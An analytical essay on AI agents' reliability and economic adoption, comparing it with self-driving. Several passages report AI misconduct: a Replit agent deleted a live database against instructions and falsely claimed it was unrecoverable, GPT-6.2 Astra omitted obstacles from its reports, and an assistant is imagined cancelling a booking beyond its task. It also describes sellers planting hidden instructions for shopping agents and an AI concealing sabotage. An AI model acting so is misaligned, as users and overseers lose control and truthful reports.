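Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet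 operators", the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Developers who had contributed little to a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Newcomers' changes should normally get more scrutiny, since newcomers are less likely to notice when an agent has misunderstood the code.

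At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for size. The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI programming tool, reached $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request. That is little compared with an engineer's salary, so the time engineers spend on review probably costs the company more than the tool does.

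### Much more code, slightly more software

A pull request is still only a step towards something that people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, together with records of when they had started using AI tools. They matched each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They estimated that developers who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone, increased their output by these amounts:

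| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an *elasticity of substitution* (how easily more of one input can replace another) of 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort.

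A single stage is enough to see what 0.25 implies. Suppose that code and human work count equally, and measure both relative to their starting levels, so that each begins at 1:

1. With X units of code and H of human work, the stage produces (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3). The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.
2. If AI doubles the code and human work stays the same, output is (½ × ⅛ + ½)^(−1/3), or about 1.21. Twice as much code gives 21% more output.
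3. If AI produces unlimited code, the first term disappears and output is (½)^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Going from twice as much code to an infinite amount adds only another five percentage points.

The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights would give a similar limit. Companies can raise the limit by letting AI do more of the later work, such as review, as the company with the doubled target did.

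Unreliability is probably only part of the explanation. People also have to decide what to build, agree on it with colleagues and persuade customers to try it, all of which would take time even if the code were perfect. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell which. They also counted only public projects, so they may have missed larger gains in the software that companies write for themselves.

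### Freelance projects that a client would accept

In most other jobs, a mistake doesn't cause a test to fail, so someone has to look at the finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how often agents complete freelance projects without human help. Clients had already paid people to do these projects, which include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis.

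Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* contains 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The index leaves out physical work and anything that involves talking to the client, so real freelance work is harder in at least that respect.

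| Date published | Best agent | Projects judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that the last figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the model. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The failure rate has fallen from 97.5% to 58.7% in a single year, which is a remarkable improvement but only about 0.2 of a nine.

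An agent with a low success rate can cost more per acceptable project than a freelancer. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount each time, 100 projects would have cost $15,000 and yielded about 16 acceptable results, at roughly $950 each. The freelancers charged about $630 on average. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would work out to about $360 per acceptable project. The client would also have to sort the good work from the bad.

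Telling an agent's good work from its bad work can take professional skill. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture, but the three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. A client would discover this only by opening the model in the right software.

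The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the judging with an agent that opened and inspected the files. After the researchers adjusted the agent to match human judges on older models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. The agent ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer choose between them. But a client who relied on it would have paid for a lot of bad work.

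Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones, unlike in METR's time-horizon tests. The agents failed to transcribe a short piece of music, but took only minutes to make some digital artwork that would take a person hours. A manager therefore can't count on an agent to succeed just because a job is short.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested agents on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded each part of a task by the standards expected of staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that their successors and four other models all fell short of the standard for an employee. An agent that earns two-thirds of the marks can still leave a colleague with a lot to do, because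 finding and fixing what is wrong or missing may require understanding the whole task.

### Customers who want a person

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. It had handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats in its first month. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. He said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality.

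Klarna kept the assistant, so the reversal was only partial. An assistant can handle two-thirds of chats well and still be unable to replace the staff who deal with the rest. Some customers only want to know when a payment is due, while others have returned half an order, received the wrong refund and then been charged a late fee, and need somebody to work out what happened. Klarna published no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the quality problem came from wrong answers and how much from customers not wanting to deal with a machine.

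### Research that runs but doesn't answer the question

Research combines programming, where agents are strong, with judgements that no test can check. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the results.

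The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may be hard to impress with a different approach. However, these researchers also knew the subject well enough to notice if an experiment ran perfectly but proved nothing, which an outside reviewer might miss.

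OpenAI's account of its own work is more favourable to agents, but it also shows how much they rely on people. According to Help Net Security, the company said in September 2026 that over half of the successful agent tasks in its four-to-eight-hour category had needed human intervention. The next month, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded on 35% of tasks of that length. If the share needing help was the same, agents completed fewer than 18% of these tasks alone. They may still have saved a lot of time, since a researcher might step in for ten minutes and get back six hours' work.

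### Companies that use agents and companies that profit

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and its figures depend on what managers say about their own companies, though a manager may not know whether a rise in profit came from AI, a price increase or a good year.

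Unreliable agents would produce this pattern, because a company that has to check every result saves little, but other causes would too. Pan and colleagues found that old computer systems and security rules had forced some teams to limit what their agents did. Staff also need time to learn how to use AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI and took about nine months to double, even with no limit on spending. A firm that began using agents in spring 2026 could hardly have reported a large profit from them by August.

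Some work may also change without disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more work. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding, and it is little help in understanding what happened to freelancers whose projects no longer exist.

### Rare failures that do a lot of damage

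In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent several days building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. Fortune and other outlets reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

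A failure that happens on one day in 1,000 will rarely show up in a trial of only a few days.

Version control alone doesn't protect against this kind of failure, because it keeps old copies of the code but not of the customer records the code uses. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating the databases agents use during development from the ones customers rely on. That reduces the harm even if the agent is no more reliable.

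Developers have begun to delay products because of such behaviour. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it had fallen short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A model can complete more tasks than its predecessor and still be a worse product if it occasionally does something nobody asked for. For example, an assistant that books the right flight would pass most tests, even if it also cancelled a hotel reservation to free up money for the fare.

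OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and resumed it after cutting off their internet access. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's tests for unwanted behaviour, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

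Omissions in an agent's report do the most harm when people read the report but not the work. If an agent couldn't run the tests and the report leaves that out, a reviewer with 40 other changes waiting may approve the code, believing it passed.

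## Is self-driving a good guide to language-model agents?

Most companies have people check their agents' work, much as driverless-car projects kept a safety driver in the front seat. Google's project took about 15 years to become a large service without safety drivers. If agents take as long, people will still be checking their work in the late 2030s. But an agent's mistakes often do less harm than a car's, and people can sometimes undo them.

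### Two arguments that start from driving

Karpathy used the comparison to explain why dependable agents are hard to build. In October 2025 he told Patel to expect a "decade of agents", not a year of them. His reasons included the march of nines and the premise that mistakes in production software, the kind customers depend on, can do as much harm as mistakes in driving. A security flaw could leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he saw almost no limit to how bad such a failure could be. He made an exception for "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary words and lets the model write it, usually for a prototype or personal use.

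His other premise was that software has more "surface area". Driving is a single activity, while software engineering covers a huge range of problems, so an agent can go wrong in more ways.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, are more concerned with how fast people can put AI to use. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. It gives several reasons, and any of them could hold without the others:

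1. Where mistakes are serious, people wait until they trust a system, and regulators often make them wait.
2. A system that can't practise safely in simulation has to learn from real use, and its makers can expand that use only gradually. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through repeated practice, but needed more than two decades because each round put people at risk.
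3. Organisations change slowly even when mistakes are cheap. Electricity did little for American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines.

Only the first two reasons depend on reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that booking travel is far less dangerous than driving, but they think its mistakes are still too expensive for an agent to learn by making them. For example, an airline couldn't let its agent strand 1,000 passengers while it learned about connecting flights.

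To support the first reason, they cite about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still use decades-old statistical methods. That may partly reflect caution, but an insurer also has little reason to replace a simple formula that is nearly as accurate as a newer method.

Their hospital example is stronger. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That is an excellent sign of sepsis in old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect it, but it is no help to a doctor who hasn't noticed the illness yet.

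Critics of the essay mostly reject its expectation that AI will behave like earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by oliviahelens, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and on making AI safe. But people's reasons for liking an argument don't show that it is wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more direct objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He accepts that progress could stall and leave AI a normal technology, but thinks this unlikely and objects to treating it as the baseline. However, Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because hospitals and airlines would still have to learn to use them. A critic therefore has to show that adoption can be fast, or that AI can do great harm even without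 fast adoption.

### Patel's objections

Patel suggested that agents might avoid the long delay that self-driving cars faced, because general models already have common sense. He compared deploying agents in a new field to sending a driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was doubtful, but conceded that a special-purpose system such as a self-driving car may be harder to build than one that draws on a general model.

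Patel also pointed out that a car has to react almost instantly, which limits the size of its model. An agent preparing a tax return can use a far larger model and take an hour. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, but expected some time pressure once millions of people were sharing the same computers. An agent's extra time can help because some models succeed much more consistently when they reason for longer.

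Patel also objected that the costs differ, because every additional driverless taxi needs a car, while another copy of an agent needs only some computing. Karpathy agreed and said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical, so he expected agents to spread faster than driverless cars. But he thought agents would face the same questions of law, insurance and public attitudes. He asked what the equivalent for agents would be of people putting a traffic cone on a Waymo, or of the remote workers whom passengers never see.

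Running many cheap copies of an agent also produces mistakes faster. Patel put the human error rate in driving at one mistake every 400,000 miles or seven years. Those figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year, roughly four times the American average, so the mileage is the better one to use. At 30 mph, 400,000 miles take about 13,300 hours. If an agent made one serious mistake in that many hours of work, a single copy running day and night would make one about every 18 months, and a thousand copies would make one about every 13 hours.

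### What changed in December 2025

Karpathy told Patel that agents "just don't work". He soon changed his mind about programming. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left the rest to agents, and by December the proportions had reversed. In a February 2026 post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

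Karpathy described the change at more length at an investors' conference in April. He later published *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which includes a transcript that a language model tidied and he read through. During a break in December, he kept asking agents for larger pieces of code and "couldn't remember the last time" he had corrected them. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, Willison describes a similar jump but dates it to November.

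Agents may have improved less abruptly than this suggests. Suppose a programmer can write a feature in an hour. Checking an agent's version takes her 20 minutes, and if it's wrong, she spends another 20 cleaning up and then writes the feature herself. Using the agent takes 20 + 80(1 − s) minutes on average, where s is its success rate. That is 64 minutes at a 45% success rate and 56 minutes at 55%, so a modest improvement would give her a reason to hand nearly all such work to the agent.

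Karpathy's experience shows that agents had become useful to an expert who watched them, largely on side projects where mistakes did little harm. In January he was still advising people with important code to watch agents "like a hawk", because they made wrong assumptions and kept building on them. In April he compared them to interns and gave an example from MenuGen, his app that illustrates restaurant menus. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent matched each payment to an account by email address. This would have passed a test that used the same address for both, but a customer who signed in with a personal address and paid with a work one might never have received the credits.

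His change of mind is therefore evidence that useful coding agents won't take a decade, but it is much weaker evidence about when agents will be able to run a payment system alone.

### Practice, repair and inspection

Language models improved early at coding partly because computers can check so much of it. Karpathy told the April audience that ordinary software automates what people can specify, while language models automate what people can verify. Developers train models on many tasks that computers score automatically, so a model can attempt a program, fail its tests and try again without harming anyone. In this respect, coding is closer to AlphaZero's chess than to driving, so Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is weaker for any work that a computer can score.

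Automatic scoring works only for qualities that somebody has found a way to measure. Karpathy complained that agents' code was often bloated and brittle even when it ran, and guessed that their training didn't reward elegance. He also said that leading models could restructure a 100,000-line program, yet might advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, which would leave the car at home. An agent's success at one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about a task for which its developers never trained or scored it.

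Being able to undo mistakes also changes which projects are worth attempting. In July 2026, Willison described programming household devices whose makers don't publish instructions for outsiders. The work used to be hard to justify because the maker could change the device at any time and break the program. With an agent, a failed attempt takes little effort, and he can throw the code away and start again, which isn't possible after a car crash.

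Agents can also look for faults before customers find them. Karpathy suggested that a company hiring a programmer should ask her to build a secure website, then set ten agents to break into it. A fault that would take thousands of years of normal use to appear might turn up overnight, because the agents can search for odd inputs instead of waiting for them. But attackers can run the same search, and agents based on one model may all miss the same mistake. In MenuGen's case, an inspecting agent would also have to check whether each customer uses only one email address, not just whether the matching worked.

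### Which jobs resemble driving?

Driving combines costly failures with few chances to undo them. Other jobs share those features to very different degrees:

| Task | Cost of one failure | How easy it is to check | Whether people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prototype or personal program | Usually minutes | Easy: run it | Yes, delete it |
| Software that holds customers' data | Up to millions of leaked records | Tests catch many faults but miss wrong assumptions | The code yes, a leak no |
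| Bookkeeping | Usually a correction, sometimes a fine | Totals are easy, categories need judgement | Easily, until someone relies on the accounts |
| Medical advice | From nothing to a death | Slow, and the adviser may never hear the outcome | Often not |
| Unattended purchasing | Usually the price | Price and quantity are easy, suitability isn't | Depends on the refund policy |

Self-driving is a poor guide to how well agents write prototypes, which they already do well enough to be useful. It is a better guide to their work on software that holds customers' data, where Karpathy's premise about the consequences of failure applies. But even there, a company can test a change on invented customers before releasing it to one real customer in a thousand.

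The long wait for self-driving cars is a weak reason to expect a long wait for agents that draft accounts for review, and a stronger one if nobody reviews the accounts. An agent that handles 500 transactions a month and gets 99% right makes about five mistakes. An accountant can correct them in minutes if she finds them before the firm files its tax return. Double-entry bookkeeping won't reveal all of them, because it catches a debit that doesn't equal its credit but not one entered in the wrong account. If the agent records a £900 roof repair as new equipment, for example, the books still balance.

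Medical advice most resembles driving, but its mistakes are harder to detect. A driverless car's sensors record a crash immediately. If an agent tells someone that his chest pain is indigestion, and he has a heart attack three days later, the agent's developers may never link the heart attack to the advice. Most questions are about coughs and rashes that would clear up anyway, so an adviser can be right nearly all the time and still miss the rare emergencies. The British study in which participants did worse with a language model than without one also shows that developers can't test the advice properly without patients. However, an agent has time to ask another question, and it can send anyone with a worrying symptom to a doctor. Those referrals narrow its operating domain but leave plenty of useful work.

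An agent that buys things without asking is easier to contain than a self-driving car because its owner can limit the possible loss. If it can spend only £50 at a time on returnable goods from approved shops, its worst ordinary mistake is an unwanted parcel. The same agent with a company credit card could buy £20,000 of non-refundable flights for the wrong week.

Karpathy's traffic cone is relevant to purchasing because purchasing also has adversaries. A dishonest seller could hide instructions in a product page that tell visiting agents to choose the most expensive version. Once the trick worked, the seller could use it on every visiting agent and change it when developers blocked it. Ordinary road hazards don't adapt like that, so a low error rate in tests with honest sellers could be misleading. *This Week in AI* (Stathopoulos and Smith, 2026), a November review of AI news, uses commerce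 as its main example of a governance problem, with businesses giving agents more abilities while restricting where they may act.

### Which dangers need a reliable agent?

Even if agents take decades to become dependable, their dangers could arrive sooner. The people who delay using an unreliable agent are mostly those who would have to answer for its failures, and a criminal who doesn't care about failed attempts has no reason to wait. This is a reason to question a review on the legal site Jotwell, which concludes from Narayanan and Kapoor's work that new laws against catastrophic harm from far more advanced AI would be premature.

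The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. A 30% success rate would be unacceptable for driving a taxi or running payroll. But at that rate, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^10). Ten attempts are too few to measure the rate well, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, the attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

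An attacker's repeated attempts may not be independent, because an agent that can't get past one company's defences might fail there every time. But the attacker can move on to another company. Like someone giving a demonstration, he can pick the cases that suit him and ignore the failures.

On a real network, a failed attempt can alert the staff. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a chance d of ending the whole effort, for instance because the company finds the intruder and shuts him out. The chance P that he eventually succeeds follows in two steps:

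1. He either succeeds now, with probability p, or fails without ending the effort, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and is back where he started. So P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P.
2. Solving for P gives P = p/(p + d(1 − p)).

| Success per attempt | If 1 failure in 10 ends the effort | If half of failures do | If every failure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24% | 6% | 3% |
| 30% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

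If defenders rarely notice failed attempts, so that only a tenth of failures end the effort, most of the danger arrives long before the agent is reliable. Raising the success rate per attempt from 3% to 30% raises the attacker's overall chance from 24% to 81%, and going on to 90% adds only 18 percentage points. Better detection helps most against unreliable attackers. If half of all failures end the effort, the overall chance falls from 81% to 46% for an attacker with 30% success per attempt, but barely changes for one with 90%.

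Failed attempts matter little to someone sending fraudulent emails. A fraudster who sends a million messages can profit even if very few succeed, since most people who see through one delete it. Searching for security flaws is similar, because the attacker can test each suspected flaw on his own copy of the program before anyone knows he is looking. Defending is harder, because a filter that stops 99% of a million fraudulent messages still lets 10,000 through.

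Other dangers do depend on high reliability. Someone following a model's instructions for making a chemical weapon gets few attempts, since each one uses up materials that suppliers may be watching and could injure him. An AI system hiding sabotage from its developers could not slip up on any day. If it had a 99% chance of getting through each day undetected, its chance of lasting a year would be less than 3%. At 99.9% per day, that chance would be about 69%. For these dangers, slow progress in reliability gives people more time to prepare.

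Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient to harm over drastically restricting AI. Greater resilience would help against cheap, repeated attacks whichever forecast is right. But if the case for waiting assumes that careful organisations will adopt AI slowly, it doesn't apply to those attacks.

Unreliability can also cause accidents. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* attributes four crashes between 2021 and 2023 to faulty software. In one, a driverless lorry hit a concrete barrier, and in another, a Cruise taxi ran into the back of a bus. Automation had moved human error from the driver to the programmer, whose mistake could stay hidden until a particular situation triggered it.

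Making an agent more reliable may at first lead to more accidents. Nobody gives a very unreliable agent control of anything important. If its failure rate falls tenfold and companies respond by giving it 100 times as much unsupervised work, the total number of failures will rise tenfold. People also watch less closely as failures become rarer, as Google found when it lent its self-driving cars to commuters. The number of accidents therefore depends on both the failure rate and how much freedom companies give agents at each stage.

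### What four slow technologies can predict

Speech recognition, machine translation, robotics and driving all took decades, but they can't show how often new technologies are slow to become products, because they weren't chosen at random. If they had been, an observer might put the chance that the next technology would be slow at five in six. But people keep citing these four because the delay was so long, and they rarely cite technologies that went quickly from demonstration to product. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give an example of such speed when they note that developers can now use a language model to build a translation app with relatively little effort.

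The four histories also overlap. Speech recognition and translation both switched from handwritten rules to statistics and later to neural networks, and all four technologies benefited from faster computers. Part of each delay was therefore a wait for the same inventions. Developers building agents today already have those inventions, so they may avoid that part of the delay.

The length of each delay depends on which events count as the start and the finish. Machine translation took 23 years if measured from the 1954 demonstration to the translation of weather forecasts in 1977, and 43 years if measured to free translation on the web. For self-driving, Karpathy counts from a 1986 demonstration at Carnegie Mellon and says the work is still unfinished, because he would count it as done only when people no longer need driving licences. The delay is 11 years if measured from Google's project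 in 2009 to the first public driverless service.

The histories are a better guide to the order in which uses become dependable than to how long each takes. Voice search worked well enough for daily use while police transcripts still needed checking. Readers accepted rough translations of web pages long before hospitals could rely on machine translation for patient instructions. Robots sorted parcels before they could tidy living rooms, and driverless taxis started in a dry suburb with wide streets. The delays were very different, but each technology spread first where mistakes did little harm or conditions varied little. If agents follow this pattern, they should be reordering printer paper from an approved supplier well before anyone can rely on them to judge whether someone's chest pain is urgent.
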